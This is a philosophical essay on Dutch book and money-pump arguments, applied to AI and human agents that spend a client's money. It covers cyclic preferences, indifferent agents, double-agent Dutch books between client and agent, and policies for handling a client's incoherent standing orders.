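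The same method works for any behaviour. AI Impacts, citing the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, explains that an agent's utility function could rate its actual history above every other history, so any behaviour is consistent with coherence. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts that his argument is technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour.

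Gustafsson replies that without a limit on redescription, no series of choices could count as irrational. His limit is the Principle of Individuation by Rational Indifference, under which two outcomes are the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. The principle allows some redescription. In an example from *Money-Pump Arguments*, someone prefers staying at home to going to Rome, going to Rome to going mountaineering, and going mountaineering to staying at home. Staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering but not when it is Rome, and a rational person can care about being a coward, so these count as two different outcomes and the preferences are not cyclic. Gustafsson does not think a rational person can care, for its own sake, about having been money-pumped. Once the chance to keep A for free has gone, it is a sunk cost.

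Obedience is a harder case. Gustafsson thinks it irrational to value sticking to one's own earlier plan for its own sake, because having adopted a plan is not in itself a reason to follow it. A client's instruction differs from such a plan because the client may still want the agent to follow it, and it seems reasonable for an employee to care about that. It is much harder to see why an agent should value accepting whatever a broker offers. Gustafsson acknowledges that restrictions like his go beyond purely formal decision theory, so they won't persuade someone who thinks rationality places only formal limits on preferences.

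Offering the agent swaps in both directions would also test the developer's description. An agent that values accepting offers would swap B for A as readily as A for B, while an agent with the original cyclic preferences would refuse to swap B for A.

A forum post, *A simple toy coherence theorem*, answers the redescription objection differently. It argues that coherence is about "utility over some specific stuff" rather than over anything at all. The theorem concerns an agent that moves between states one step at a time, knows exactly where each action leads, and values only the state it ends in. Suppose the agent could move from any state to any other but always stays where it is. This is optimal only if each state is at least as good as every other, which means that all the states are equally good and the agent doesn't care where it ends up. If the steps along the way could also have value,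 any behaviour would be optimal for some set of values, because whatever the agent does could be given a large enough value. The developer did this by assigning a value to each act of obedience.

The same reasoning applies to the purchasing agent with cyclic preferences. Let A₀ mean ending with supplier A and none of the client's money spent, and A₁ mean ending with A and $100 spent, and likewise for B and C. Suppose the agent faces a single, final offer.

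- It would pay $100 to move from A to C, from C to B or from B to A. So C₁ is at least as good as A₀, B₁ is at least as good as C₀, and A₁ is at least as good as B₀.
- It would refuse to pay $100 for any of these moves in reverse. So A₀ is at least as good as B₁, C₀ is at least as good as A₁, and B₀ is at least as good as C₁.

Together these give

C₁ ≥ A₀ ≥ B₁ ≥ C₀ ≥ A₁ ≥ B₀ ≥ C₁

The chain starts and ends with C₁, so the agent's choices can all be optimal only if all six outcomes are equally good. An agent that values only the final supplier and the final balance must then be indifferent to both. But indifference doesn't explain why it reliably accepts some swaps and refuses the reverse ones. Neither does a hidden wish to spend the client's money, because the agent would then pay for the reverse swaps too.

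The post does not settle which "specific stuff" to use to measure waste when an agent spends someone else's money. The coherent agent that paid $5,000 for supplier A wasted the client's dollars if the broker would have taken less, but it wasted nothing if waste is measured by the suppliers it wanted. A client deciding whether to keep the agent has good reason to count the dollars. On Gustafsson's account, though, the dollars are relevant to the agent's rationality only if the agent cares about them too.

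## If the loss is only a symptom, does it matter who bears it?

Many philosophers who defend the Dutch book argument favor a diagnostic reading, on which a loss only reveals a defect that the agent's beliefs already had. On the practical reading, incoherent beliefs are bad because they bring losses. If the diagnostic reading is right, the defect might exist even when a client bears the loss and the agent doesn't mind.

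The practical reading is hard to defend even for someone who bets her own money, since she may never meet a clever bookmaker and can refuse to bet if she does. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, notes that even if incoherence did cause her practical trouble, this would not obviously show that anything was wrong with her beliefs as beliefs.

Suppose a client threatens to fire any buyer whose degrees of belief violate the axioms of probability. The buyer now has a good reason to become coherent, but the threat is no evidence that her beliefs misrepresented anything. The client could just as well have threatened to fire the coherent buyers. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, makes a similar point about the benefits of a belief. If psychologists discovered that only people with paranoid delusions have consistent preferences, that would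 not make the delusions rational.

### One option under two descriptions

The diagnostic reading goes back to Frank Ramsey's 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". Ramsey wrote that someone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability would choose differently depending on how the same options were presented, which he called absurd. He then added that a cunning bettor could make such a person lose no matter what happened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he mentioned this loss only in passing, and philosophers still disagree about what he meant to show.

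Brian Skyrms treated the order of those two remarks as significant. On his interpretation, the person is already in a bad state because he evaluates the same option differently under different descriptions, and the bettor only illustrates it. Armendt's *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* (1993) builds on Skyrms and calls this state divided-mind inconsistency.

The purchasing agent that is 51% confident there will be a dock strike and 51% confident there won't be one has a divided mind in this sense. It values a contract that pays $1,000 if there is a strike at $510, and a contract that pays $1,000 if there isn't at $510 as well. Together the contracts pay the client exactly $1,000 whatever happens, yet the agent values them at $1,020 when they are offered separately and $1,000 when they are offered as a package. A bookmaker can profit by selling them separately at the higher valuation,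 but the agent's valuations conflict even if no bookmaker exploits them.

Armendt allows that the flaw may be minor, or so well rewarded that the agent does better to keep it. He regards it as a flaw in the agent's judgments, not necessarily in the agent.

On this account, the agent need not own the $1,000 but must value it. If its concern weight, λ, is zero, it assigns no value to either contract or to the certain $1,000. These valuations are consistent, so the agent does not have a divided mind about the client's money.

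The inconsistency may reappear when the stakes are something other than money. Suppose the agent cares about fast delivery and counts every hour equally. One voucher speeds up a delivery by 24 hours if there is a strike, and another does so if there isn't. If the agent is 51% confident that there will be a strike and 51% confident that there won't, each voucher is worth a delay of up to 12.24 hours to it, so it would accept a delay of 12.2 hours for each. It then accepts 24.4 hours of delay to save 24, whether or not there is a strike. On Armendt's account, the agent's indifference to money hides the flaw in its choices about money but not in its choices about delay. It is less clear what he could say about an agent that cares about nothing.

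### Beliefs without preferences

In *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, Christensen thinks an agent with beliefs about the world but no preferences could still have defective beliefs. If such an agent is more confident that it will rain than that it will either rain or snow, something is surely wrong with its beliefs. He argues that it would be a strain to say the real problem is that the agent would have inconsistent preferences if it ever developed any.

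Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti would have resisted the example, because they defined degrees of belief in terms of preferences. On their definition, an inconsistency in someone's beliefs just is an inconsistency in her preferences. Christensen replies that degrees of belief explain much more than choices. For example, a friend is sad because she has little confidence that she will get a job, and a film character grows more afraid as he becomes more confident that a stranger is in the house. It seems arbitrary to single out the link to preferences as what makes a state a belief.

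He also sees a tension in using the definition to defend the axioms of probability. The axioms are an interesting standard only because a person's beliefs can fail to fit together. For example, she may be confident of rain but less confident of rain or snow. If one belief can fail to produce another, we have no reason to insist that it must produce the matching preference.

Armendt doesn't define beliefs through bets either, so their disagreement is narrower. Armendt locates the irrationality in the conflicting evaluations, but Christensen explicitly rejects that view and locates the irrationality in the beliefs.

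### Christensen's premises with a client's money

Christensen says that a degree of belief sanctions certain odds as fair, meaning that it justifies indifference between the two sides of a bet at those odds. This gives him the link he needs between beliefs and bets, one that is neither a definition nor a psychological law. In 1996 he added the condition "other things being equal", since a person may have good reasons to avoid a fair bet. The philosopher Patrick Maher objected that if the odds turned out to be defective, the fault might lie in those other things and not in the beliefs.

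Christensen's reply in 2001 was to restrict the argument to what he calls a simple agent, who values money, values every dollar equally, and values nothing else. Given the theorem that incoherent degrees of belief always allow a set of bets with a sure loss, the argument needs three premises:

1. A simple agent's degrees of belief sanction as fair any bets of money at the matching odds.
2. For a simple agent, a set of odds offered together is defective if someone can use it to construct bets that are certain to cost him money.
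3. If a simple agent's beliefs sanction each of the odds in a defective set, his beliefs are rationally defective.

Suppose now that the money belongs to a client and that the purchasing agent values every dollar the client has equally and nothing else. The premises become:

1. This agent's degrees of belief sanction as fair any bets of the client's money at the matching odds.
2. For this agent, a set of odds is defective if someone can use it to construct bets that are certain to cost the client money.
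3. If this agent's beliefs sanction each of the odds in a defective set, its beliefs are rationally defective.

These are as plausible as the originals, because what makes an agent simple is what it values, not what it owns.

If λ is zero, the first premise becomes trivial. The agent's lack of concern for the client's money justifies its indifference between the two sides of a bet with that money at any odds, whatever its beliefs. The second premise is false. Christensen calls a set of odds defective when it guarantees that the agent ends up worse off by the agent's own values, and losing the client's money doesn't make this agent worse off. The third premise then doesn't apply, because none of the odds are defective.

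We can repair the argument by asking what the same beliefs would justify for someone who did value the money. Suppose the agent only writes forecasts, and reports a 51% chance of a strike and a 51% chance of no strike. Whatever the agent's λ, a client who adopted both figures and valued every dollar equally would be justified in paying $509 for each contract, and would be certain to lose $18.

Christensen needs a step of this kind anyway, because he accepts that no simple agent has ever existed. A referee asked him why the argument doesn't show only that incoherent beliefs are irrational for simple agents. He answered that the simple agent's values only make the defect easy to see, and that we have no reason to think they create it. He also mentions paying off the bets in whatever the agent values, as with the delivery vouchers. That would extend the argument beyond simple agents, but not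 to an agent that values nothing.

The repaired premise is about which bets the agent's present beliefs would justify, not what the agent would do if it began to care about money. As Christensen points out, the circumstances that gave a being its first values might also change its beliefs.

On Christensen's reading, the beliefs are equally faulty no matter who bears the loss, or whether anyone ever does. They do have to belong to a single agent, since two people who merely disagree, such as a husband and wife, can also lose money between them. But an actual loss is evidence of faulty beliefs only if the agent cares about the loss, because we can't infer an indifferent agent's beliefs from how it bets the client's money.

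Even when an agent does care, the fault may lie outside its beliefs. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) imagines a person who reacts to falling in love by eating only mud and leaves for a week. We would blame the reaction, not the love, and a sure loss might likewise come from a bad way of acting on one's beliefs. Incoherent beliefs also don't always produce losses. If a Dutch book requires 1,000 bets and each degree of belief has an independent 99% chance of leading to the matching bet, the agent makes all 1,000 only about once in 23,000 tries.

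### Whether fair bets must be fair together

Maher's other criticism is that the 1996 version needs a further premise, namely that if someone's beliefs sanction each of two bets as fair, they also sanction the two bets taken together. Defending this premise by appeal to the rule for adding the probabilities of incompatible claims would beg the question, since that rule is part of what the argument should establish. Christensen denies that he uses Maher's premise, but admits that the same worry arises about his own third premise.

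A forecaster with almost no evidence about the docks might be one-third confident that there will be a strike and one-third confident that there won't. By her figures, a fair price is about $333 for a contract that pays $1,000 if there is a strike, and the same for one that pays $1,000 if there isn't. If she sold both, she would collect about $667 and certainly pay out $1,000. She could reply that she would never sell both at that price, because she knows that one of them will pay out. Her low figures reflect only how little evidence she has on either side. Dempster–Shafer theory allows degrees of belief like hers.

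Everyone agrees that bets can affect each other's value. In an example of Armendt's, a man with $2 needs $1 for the bus and would like $6 for a taxi. He will risk $1 for a chance at the taxi, but he won't make two such bets, because if he lost both he would have to walk home. Christensen's simple agent never has this problem, because he values every dollar equally. Christensen argues that without such effects, bets that are acceptable separately should be acceptable together, and this seems right even to people with no opinion about how probabilities add.

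Armendt has a reply that relies less on intuition, but it covers only half the cases. He argues that someone who gives extra weight to combined losses should also change her odds when the stakes double, so she is really objecting to the idea that a degree of belief stays the same whatever the stakes. His reply applies when two bets together seem worth less than the sum of their separate prices, as with the 51% figures. The cautious forecaster values the pair at more than that sum, and Armendt concedes that his reply doesn't rule this out. Christensen's intuition is still the best answer to her, though he does not claim that it is a knockdown argument.

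The word "sanction" causes a different problem. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* objects that if it means only that a belief gives some reason to bet, the argument would imply that some perfectly reasonable beliefs are irrational. Believing that a car is two years old is some reason to pay £5,000 for it, and believing that it has done 200,000 miles is some reason to sell it for £500. Doing both would lose £4,500, but nothing is wrong with having both beliefs. If the beliefs instead fully justify the bets, the argument seems to defeat itself, because it concludes that the beliefs are irrational, and someone with irrational beliefs should correct them before betting.

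Christensen can avoid the second problem by making the premise conditional. If a simple agent's beliefs were not defective, they would justify betting at the matching odds. But beliefs that are not defective could not justify a set of bets that is certain to lose. So the 51% beliefs are defective, and the argument never assumes that defective beliefs justify anything.

### The comparison with logic

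Defenders of the diagnostic reading often compare incoherent degrees of belief with logically inconsistent beliefs. Vineberg examines this comparison in *Coherence and Epistemic Rationality* and argues that rationality doesn't require coherence and that incoherence need not involve fallacious reasoning. The two clearly differ in at least one way, since a degree of belief is neither true nor false. Someone who believes outright that there will be a strike and also that there won't must have a false belief, but someone who is 51% confident of each need not.

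Mahtani's *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* offers a closer parallel. A set of sentences is logically inconsistent if no interpretation of its words makes all of them true. On Mahtani's definition, an agent is incoherent if it would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims involved. If "there will be a strike" meant that it will snow, the two $509 contracts would still lose $18, so the fault lies in the form of the beliefs, not in any facts about the docks. But the definition still refers to bets the agent would accept as fair, so it needs the same repair as before to cover an indifferent agent.

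Another reply doesn't rely on bets. Christensen points to James Joyce's 1998 argument, which supports the probability axioms through the accuracy of degrees of belief. If a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0, inaccuracy can be measured by adding the squared distances between those values and the agent's degrees of belief. Whether or not there is a strike, the 51% figures score 0.49² + 0.51² = 0.5002. Two figures of 50% would score 0.5, which is slightly less inaccurate in either case. This comparison involves no money, so it applies whether or not the agent cares about the client's account. It does assume that squared distance is a good measure of inaccuracy.

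### From beliefs to preferences

Gustafsson's account of money pumps also sounds diagnostic, since he locates the irrationality in the structure of the preferences and considers the size of the loss unimportant. But Christensen's way of making the bearer of the loss irrelevant doesn't carry over to preferences. Christensen can keep an agent's beliefs fixed and imagine it with different values. If an agent has cyclic preferences and is indifferent to the client's money, making it care about the money changes the preferences we are assessing. The new agent pays to go round the cycle, but the fault could lie in the combination of the cycle and the new concern.

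Christensen recognises this limit in his answer to the referee. He writes that if the basic defect were in the simple agent's preferences, it would be unclear why it should extend to agents with very different preferences. His other main argument for coherent beliefs doesn't help here, because it assumes that rational preferences are consistent. Gustafsson can vary the offers an agent faces because he holds that its rationality can't depend on which offers it happens to get, but he has no similar premise that lets him vary what the agent cares about.

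The indifferent agent still has real preferences. According to *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning*, someone who prefers one option to another will typically hope for it, intend to choose it and fear getting the other, and these attitudes are as central to the preference as a willingness to pay. So an agent can prefer supplier C to A even if it would never give up anything to get C instead.

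Ramsey's complaint that choices would depend on the form of the offers suggests what might be wrong with cyclic preferences when the agent loses nothing it values. Suppose the client asks the agent to compare two of three suppliers, then compare the winner with the third. If the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no money changes hands, but its final choice depends on which pair it compares first.

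| First comparison | Winner faces | Result if it takes each choice as it comes | Result if it looks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | C | C | B |
| B or C | A | A | C |
| C or A | B | B | A |

The same three suppliers are available each time, but the order of the comparisons decides which one gets the contract. Looking ahead changes which supplier the agent chooses, but the choice still depends on the order. An agent that considered all three equally good might also choose differently in different orders, but it would have no reason to mind. The agent with cyclic preferences would always have preferred one of the other suppliers to the one it ends up with.

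This is a strange way to choose, but calling it irrational requires a new premise. C is a different supplier, not A without the fee, so an agent that ends up with A when C was available hasn't paid for something it could have kept for free. A critic could insist that a rational agent must be able to choose from any set of options without passing over one it prefers. Someone who thinks cyclic preferences can be rational will reject that requirement, because it rules out such preferences almost directly. Ramsey himself didn't derive transitivity from anything more basic. In a passage that *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized* quotes, he lists it among the laws of preference that a consistent person obeys.

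## When the inconsistency lies between agent and principal

A client's account can suffer a sure loss if two people who trade from it disagree, even if both are coherent.

### The Double Agent Dutch Book

Christensen's *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs* (1991) calls this a Double Agent Dutch Book. His example, quoted at length in Easwaran and Stern's *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, is set on a shopping trip. He is 25% confident that it will rain that day, and his wife is 50% confident. A bookmaker offers him a bet on which he pays $3 if it rains and wins $1 if it doesn't. The bet is fair at 25% confidence, so he accepts. The bookmaker then offers Christensen's wife a bet on which she wins $2 if it rains and pays $2 if it doesn't. That bet is fair at 50% confidence, so she accepts too.

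| Weather | His bet | Her bet | Joint assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | −$3 | +$2 | −$1 |
| No rain | +$1 | −$2 | −$1 |

Neither spouse has violated the axioms of probability. He is 25% confident of rain and 75% confident of no rain, and she is 50% confident of each.

The same thing can happen to a client and a purchasing agent when both trade from the client's account. Suppose the client is 25% confident that dock workers will strike next month, and the agent is 50% confident. The client sells the bookmaker a contract for $260 that pays $1,000 if there is a strike. The agent buys an identical contract from the bookmaker for $490. If there is a strike, the account pays out $1,000 and receives $1,000. If there isn't, no more money changes hands. Either way, the account loses $230.

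The client valued the contract at $250 and expected to gain $10 by selling it, while the agent valued it at $500 and expected to make the client $10 by buying it. As in an ordinary Dutch book, how much the agent cares about the client's money makes no difference, as long as the agent cares at all.

| Trades made | Expected result, by the client's figures | Expected result, by the agent's figures |
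|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $0 |
| Only the client sells | +$10 | −$240 |
| Only the agent buys | −$240 | +$10 |
| Both | −$230 | −$230 |

Each party expects its own trade to add $10 to the account, whatever the other party does. Yet both would prefer that neither had traded. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party's best choice leads to a result that both like less than another possible result. Such dilemmas usually arise because the parties want different things, but here both want the account to grow and disagree only about the strike.

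### Solidarity

Christensen's real target was Reflection, a principle about one person's beliefs over time that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. Reflection says that your degree of belief in a claim, on the supposition that you will later believe it to a certain degree, must equal that later degree. Anyone who violates Reflection is open to a Dutch Strategy, which is a Dutch book with the bets spread over time. Christensen's mock principle, Solidarity, replaces the future self with a spouse. It says that a husband must be 50% confident of rain on the supposition that his wife is.

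A Double Agent Dutch Strategy works against people who violate Solidarity, and they don't even have to disagree. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2011), in *Bets on Hats*, give a general recipe, which we can apply to the client and the agent. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 40% chance that the client's confidence in a strike will be 50% or lower. The agent would put that down to wishful thinking, and on that supposition would still be 75% confident of a strike. The bookmaker sells the agent two bets, both fair by its figures:

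- The first costs $750 and pays $1,000 if there is a strike. The bookmaker refunds the price if the client's confidence turns out to be above 50%.
- The second costs $100 and pays $250 if the client's confidence turns out to be 50% or lower.

If the client's confidence is above 50%, the bookmaker refunds the first bet and keeps the $100 for the second. If it is 50% or lower, he pays the client $500 for a contract that pays him $1,000 if there is a strike. The payments for a strike then cancel out, and the account loses $250 on the difference in price and gains $150 on the second bet. The account loses $100 overall in both cases, and in the first case the client may have exactly the same confidence as the agent.

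Christensen considers Solidarity absurd. He and his wife may reasonably have started from different assumptions about the weather, and sharing a bank account doesn't require either of them to give those assumptions up. He concludes that consistency is an ideal for individuals and not for couples. He argues that if Dutch Strategies don't support Solidarity, they don't support Reflection either.

Bovens and Rabinowicz agree that Solidarity is implausible, but deny that this discredits Dutch Strategies. They imagine a silly principle that everyone should be 90% confident of "rain or no rain". A person who is 95% confident violates this principle, and a bookmaker can exploit her. Her loss shows that something is wrong with 95%, but not that 90% is right. Likewise, the couple's loss may reveal that they don't trust each other's judgment without showing that each must adopt the other's figures.

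A shared loss therefore does not by itself create a duty to agree. If it did, two people would have to revise their beliefs about the weather when they opened a joint account, and would be free of that duty when they closed it, though neither event is evidence about rain. The loss also doesn't determine what they should believe, since the account would be equally safe from this bookmaker whether their shared confidence was 25%, 50% or 90%.

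*Should we agree?* (2022), a blog post, identifies the premise that a defender of such a duty needs. The premise is roughly that it is irrational for the members of a group to have beliefs that require certain choices if other choices would have left the group better off whatever happened. The post traces the group argument to J. Ryder in 1981 and Donald Gillies in 1991, says that it fails, and promises a better one for the same conclusion.

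### Whether delegation calls for more agreement

Neither spouse in Christensen's story works for the other. A purchasing agent gets its authority from the client and should serve the client's ends, and the client may have hired it because the agent knows more. These differences could strengthen the demand for agreement.

Some philosophers think the demand is already strong for spouses. Rowbottom (2013), in *Group level interpretations of probability*, asks how it could be rational for a couple to keep losing joint funds to a bookmaker when they could talk to each other. He says he consults his wife before investing a significant sum of their shared money.

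Easwaran and Stern generalise this reply. On their view, people are under rational pressure to be consistent with one another to the extent that they share something they value and can coordinate to promote it. The couple's disagreement about rain, harmless in the parking lot, matters once they are inside buying that evening's dinner. If she expects sun and buys strawberries and cheese for a picnic, while he expects rain and buys a roast to eat by the fire, they will have wasted money whatever the weather.

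A client and an agent usually resemble the couple inside the store because they both want the account to do well, can talk to each other, and trade for a common purpose. A more direct argument for treating them as one decision-maker is that the account behaves like a single trader who values the strike contract at $250 in the morning and $500 in the afternoon, having learned nothing in between. Such a trader would seem incoherent.

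But the two conditions, shared values and the ability to coordinate, can fail. Easwaran and Stern imagine Paul, a congressman, whose actions combine with those of Nancy, from the opposing party, to hurt Paul's party. Nobody has been irrational, because Nancy doesn't want Paul's party to do well. An agent that is indifferent to the client's money is in Nancy's position. Easwaran and Stern also imagine Sheldon, a billionaire who shares Paul's aims but is forbidden by law to coordinate with him. An agent that has to trade overnight, when it can't reach the client, is in much the same position as Sheldon. Both conditions come in degrees, so the pressure to agree does too.

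Even a devoted agent in constant contact with its client has reasons to keep its own opinion. The client may be paying for independent judgment, and wouldn't get it from an agent that had to match the client's 25% confidence. The agent may also work for several clients. If one is 25% confident of a strike and another is 60% confident, the agent can't agree with both. Easwaran and Stern discuss a similar problem for Angela, a chemist, Lutheran and party leader whose three groups disagree, but leave open which group should come first.

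It is also unclear how the client and the agent should reach agreement. Both could move to the midpoint, 37.5%. If we measure inaccuracy by squared distance from the truth, as in the previous section, this lowers their combined inaccuracy by about 0.03 whether or not there is a strike. But as Easwaran and Stern say, combined accuracy matters only to people who care about it. A client who relies on the agent's forecast wants that forecast to be accurate, and moving to the midpoint could make it less accurate.

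Miller (2022), in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, describes a related problem in which two diners add up the same bill and get different totals. If they split the difference, they are assuming that both made mistakes and that the mistakes exactly cancel. They need a checker whom both trust, or enough other people for a reliable vote. A client can break the tie by giving an order, but its authority doesn't make its figure more accurate. Miller cites a computer science result that a chain of command doesn't ensure reliable agreement if the commander may be faulty too.

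These objections count much more against making the agent share the client's beliefs than against making it trade on agreed figures. Easwaran and Stern mention "institutional credences", degrees of belief that someone uses when acting for an organisation, though they doubt that these differ sharply from private ones. An agent could trade for the client as if the chance of a strike were 25%, advise the client that 50% is nearer the truth, and use 60% when trading for someone else.

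So it is reasonable to criticise client and agent as one unit for how they trade, provided they share an interest in the account and could have coordinated, but the same loss is poor evidence against the beliefs of either. Kopec (2017), in *A New Group Dutch Book Argument*, is similarly cautious. He repairs Gillies's argument but finds that it needs further assumptions to show what groups ought to do, and that it then covers fewer groups than Gillies intended.

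### The hats

Disagreement can arise even without distrust or different starting assumptions. In a puzzle from Bovens and Rabinowicz, Alice, Barbara and Carol share a fund that each can trade from independently. All three want only to increase the fund, and they start with the same beliefs. They are fully rational and know this about each other.

Three women put on hats in the dark. A separate toss of a fair coin has made each hat black or white. When the lights go on, each woman sees the other two hats but not her own. The bets are on the claim that the hats are not all the same colour, which is true in six of the eight possible combinations.

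In the dark, all three are therefore 75% confident of the claim, and one of them pays the bookmaker $3 for a bet that pays $4 if it is true. Once the lights are on, at least one woman always sees two matching hats. She is now 50% confident, because the claim is true only if her own hat is different. The bookmaker offers $2 for a single bet with the same $4 payout, which is a fair price at 50%. If someone sells it to him, the two payouts cancel and the fund loses $1, although nobody has reasoned badly about the hats.

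Here, rational people with a common goal seem to form an irrational group. Bovens and Rabinowicz had hoped to show this, but they found a flaw in the argument. Suppose Alice sees two matching hats and expects the others to offer to sell whenever they see two matching hats.

- If her hat is different, Barbara and Carol each see two different colours. They know the claim is true and won't sell. If Alice sells, the fund receives $2 and pays out $4.
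- If her hat matches, Barbara and Carol also see matching hats and will offer to sell. The fund gains $2 whether or not Alice offers.

Her offer changes the outcome only when it harms the fund. If she holds back, the fund has an even chance of gaining $2 or nothing on the second bet, an average gain of $1, compared with an average of zero if she offers. So she has reason to depart from the plan of selling whenever she is 50% confident, and the bookmaker can't count on finding a seller. If the plan is instead that all three always refuse, nobody has reason to depart from it, even if each of them might occasionally offer by mistake.

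The effect on the fund is easiest to see by combining both bets.

| Who offers to sell after the lights go on | Result for the fund | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who sees two matching hats | −$1 every time | −$1 |
| Only Alice, if she sees two matching hats | +$1 or −$1, equally likely | $0 |
| Nobody | +$1 three times in four, −$3 otherwise | $0 |

Bovens and Rabinowicz conclude from the case that the price at which someone will bet need not match her degree of belief when the result also depends on what others choose. In their view, the case doesn't show individual rationality adding up to group irrationality.

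This defence works only if there are several potential sellers. Bovens and Rabinowicz point out that if only one person can be willing to sell, as with Christensen and his wife, that person has no such reason to hold back and the Dutch book succeeds. A client with one agent is in the same position as the couple. A client with three agents might be better off, since the puzzle also works when a fourth person, who has no hat and can't see the others, buys the first bet.

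The hats example also helps show when a client should defer to an agent that knows more. In the dark, each woman is certain that one of them will soon have more evidence and be 50% confident. She is still right to remain 75% confident, because that person won't have everybody's evidence. Bovens and Rabinowicz tentatively propose that you need to defer to someone only if you consider her rational, think she started from the same assumptions as you, and expect her to have all your evidence and that of everyone else you trust in this way. An agent that reads every shipping report may still not know what a union official told the client over lunch. Until the client passes that on, this principle doesn't require either of them to defer.

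### Protecting the account without shared beliefs

The bookmaker's scheme requires two parties who can trade independently from one account, so the simplest remedy is to let only one of them trade. If only the agent can trade, it buys the strike contract for $490, and the account gains $510 if there is a strike and loses $490 if there isn't, so a loss is no longer certain. But the client, who is 25% confident of a strike, still expects to lose $240, so it has to trust the agent's judgment or limit the size of the agent's bets.

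If the agent and client both continue to trade, they could agree to disclose their positions before either trades, and not to bet against each other without discussing it first. An agent that learns of the client's position only after the client has sold a contract for $260 still expects to gain $10 by buying one for $490, so it has no reason to stop. The two may still disagree about the strike after their discussion, as long as they don't both trade on their opinions.

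With netting, the client and the agent both send their orders to a single desk, which cancels opposing orders before any reach the bookmaker, so the method doesn't rely on either of them showing restraint. If the client wants to sell one contract and the agent wants to buy three, the desk buys two.

The desk has to compare the contracts' payoffs, not just their names. *Should we agree?* notes that people's beliefs can conflict even if they have no opinions about the same claim. Say the client is 60% confident that the docks will close on Monday, and the agent is 80% confident that they will close on both Monday and Tuesday. The bookmaker buys a $1,000 contract on Monday from the client for $610 and sells the agent a $1,000 contract on both days for $790. The second contract pays only if the first does, so the account loses at least $180. To catch this, the desk would have to add up the payments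 for each possible outcome and reject any combination of bets that always loses. It would also have to include bets the account already holds, because the bookmaker may wait a week before making his second offer.

Another remedy is to agree on prices. Rowbottom treats a group's degrees of belief as betting rates its members have agreed on, not as beliefs they all hold. If the client and the agent settle on 40% for a strike, neither will sell the $1,000 contract for less than $400 or pay more than $400 for it, so the bookmaker can't profit by buying from one and selling to the other. Easwaran and Stern's reason for agreeing on rates instead of a list of permitted trades is that nobody can foresee every offer. But the agreed rates must satisfy the axioms of probability, or the bookmaker could use an ordinary Dutch book against the account.

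## When the principal's own preferences are incoherent

One principal with incoherent preferences is enough to produce a sure loss, even if the agent makes no mistakes. The agent loses the money by doing what the principal prefers.

### Three flights and a standing order

A client has to fly to a conference and uses a booking agent, which could be a person or software. Three flights cost the same.

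| Flight | Departs | Journey |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7:00 | 7 hours |
| B | 7:40 | 8 hours |
| C | 8:20 | 9 hours |

When two flights leave within an hour of each other, the client prefers the shorter journey. Otherwise she prefers the later flight, because she hates early starts. Flights A, B and C leave 40 minutes apart, in that order, and each takes longer than the one before. She therefore prefers A to B and B to C, but she prefers C to A because C leaves 80 minutes later.

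She books A and gives the agent a standing order to switch whenever a seat opens on a flight she prefers to the one she holds. The airline charges $40 per change, and she would pay at least $45 for any of the three switches. A seat opens on C, then on B, then on A again. The agent switches each time, so the client ends up back on A having paid $120 in fees, though nobody set out to exploit her.

She might have done better without the agent. If she knew which seats would open and in what order, she could work backward like the shopkeeper in the three-trade pump, switch once to C, and stop after paying only $40. Under the standing order she loses this protection, because the agent compares only the flight she holds with the one on offer.

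### Whose irrationality the loss reveals

On Gustafsson's premises, the fault is in the client's preferences, and it was there before she hired anyone. She minds losing the $120. It doesn't matter that the agent made the switches for her, because the argument requires only that such a series of offers be possible.

Whether the agent is irrational too depends on what it values. If it cares only about carrying out orders, it got what it wanted three times. If it also cares about the client's money but thinks obeying her is worth more than $40, it gave up the money for something it values more, like an employee who carries out a wasteful instruction. But if it has adopted her preferences, including the cycle and the dislike of fees, the argument applies to it as well. A developer who trains an agent to want whatever its user wants will also give it the user's cyclic preferences.

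The three fees alone do not prove that the client has cyclic preferences. She would also have paid them if the agent had followed its own cyclic preferences instead of hers, or if she had changed her mind twice.

### Four policies for the agent

Suppose the agent notices the cycle. It would like to do what is best by the client's own lights, but they don't pick out a best result. Write X < Y when she prefers Y to X. Then:

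A, no fees < C, $40 spent < B, $80 spent < A, $120 spent < A, no fees

She would pay for the switch in each of the first three steps. The last step holds because she would rather have the $120. Whatever the agent does, she would prefer one of the other results, but only the last comparison would hold no matter how her preferences between flights were made coherent.

| Policy | Result for the client | What she would rather have | Authority the agent needs |
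|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out each preference | A, $120 spent | A with no fees | to trade as instructed |
| Refuse the switch that completes the cycle | B, $80 spent | A, even for another $40 | to ignore a standing order |
| Ask her first | whatever she chooses, less some time | depends on her answer | to delay |
| Choose a coherent substitute | A, B or C, with $0, $80 or $40 spent | one of the flights it rules out | to decide which of her preferences count |

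Refusing only the last switch is an odd place to stop, because it leaves her on B with $80 spent, and she preferred A to B before she spent anything. Thornley's rule for agents with incomplete preferences is never to accept something worse than what one has already turned down. This rule would stop the agent one switch earlier. The agent gave up A to get C, and she likes B less than A, so it would refuse B. That would leave her on C with $40 spent, which she prefers to her original booking. But if she had started on B and seats had opened on A, C and B, in that order, the same rule would have left her on A. Her preferences are the same in both cases, so her first booking determines which of them the agent ignores.

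Asking the client helps only if the agent asks about all three flights together. If it asks "A or B?", she will say A, which it already knows. It should tell her, before the first switch if possible, that following her preferences could cost her $120 and leave her with the flight she started with, and then ask which of the three she wants. Her answer may be a new decision rather than a preference she already had, but it will still be hers. Asking interrupts her, which she may have hired the agent to avoid, and the seat may sell while she thinks. If she would pay $10 to avoid the interruption, asking is worthwhile to save $120 but not to save a 50-cent fee.

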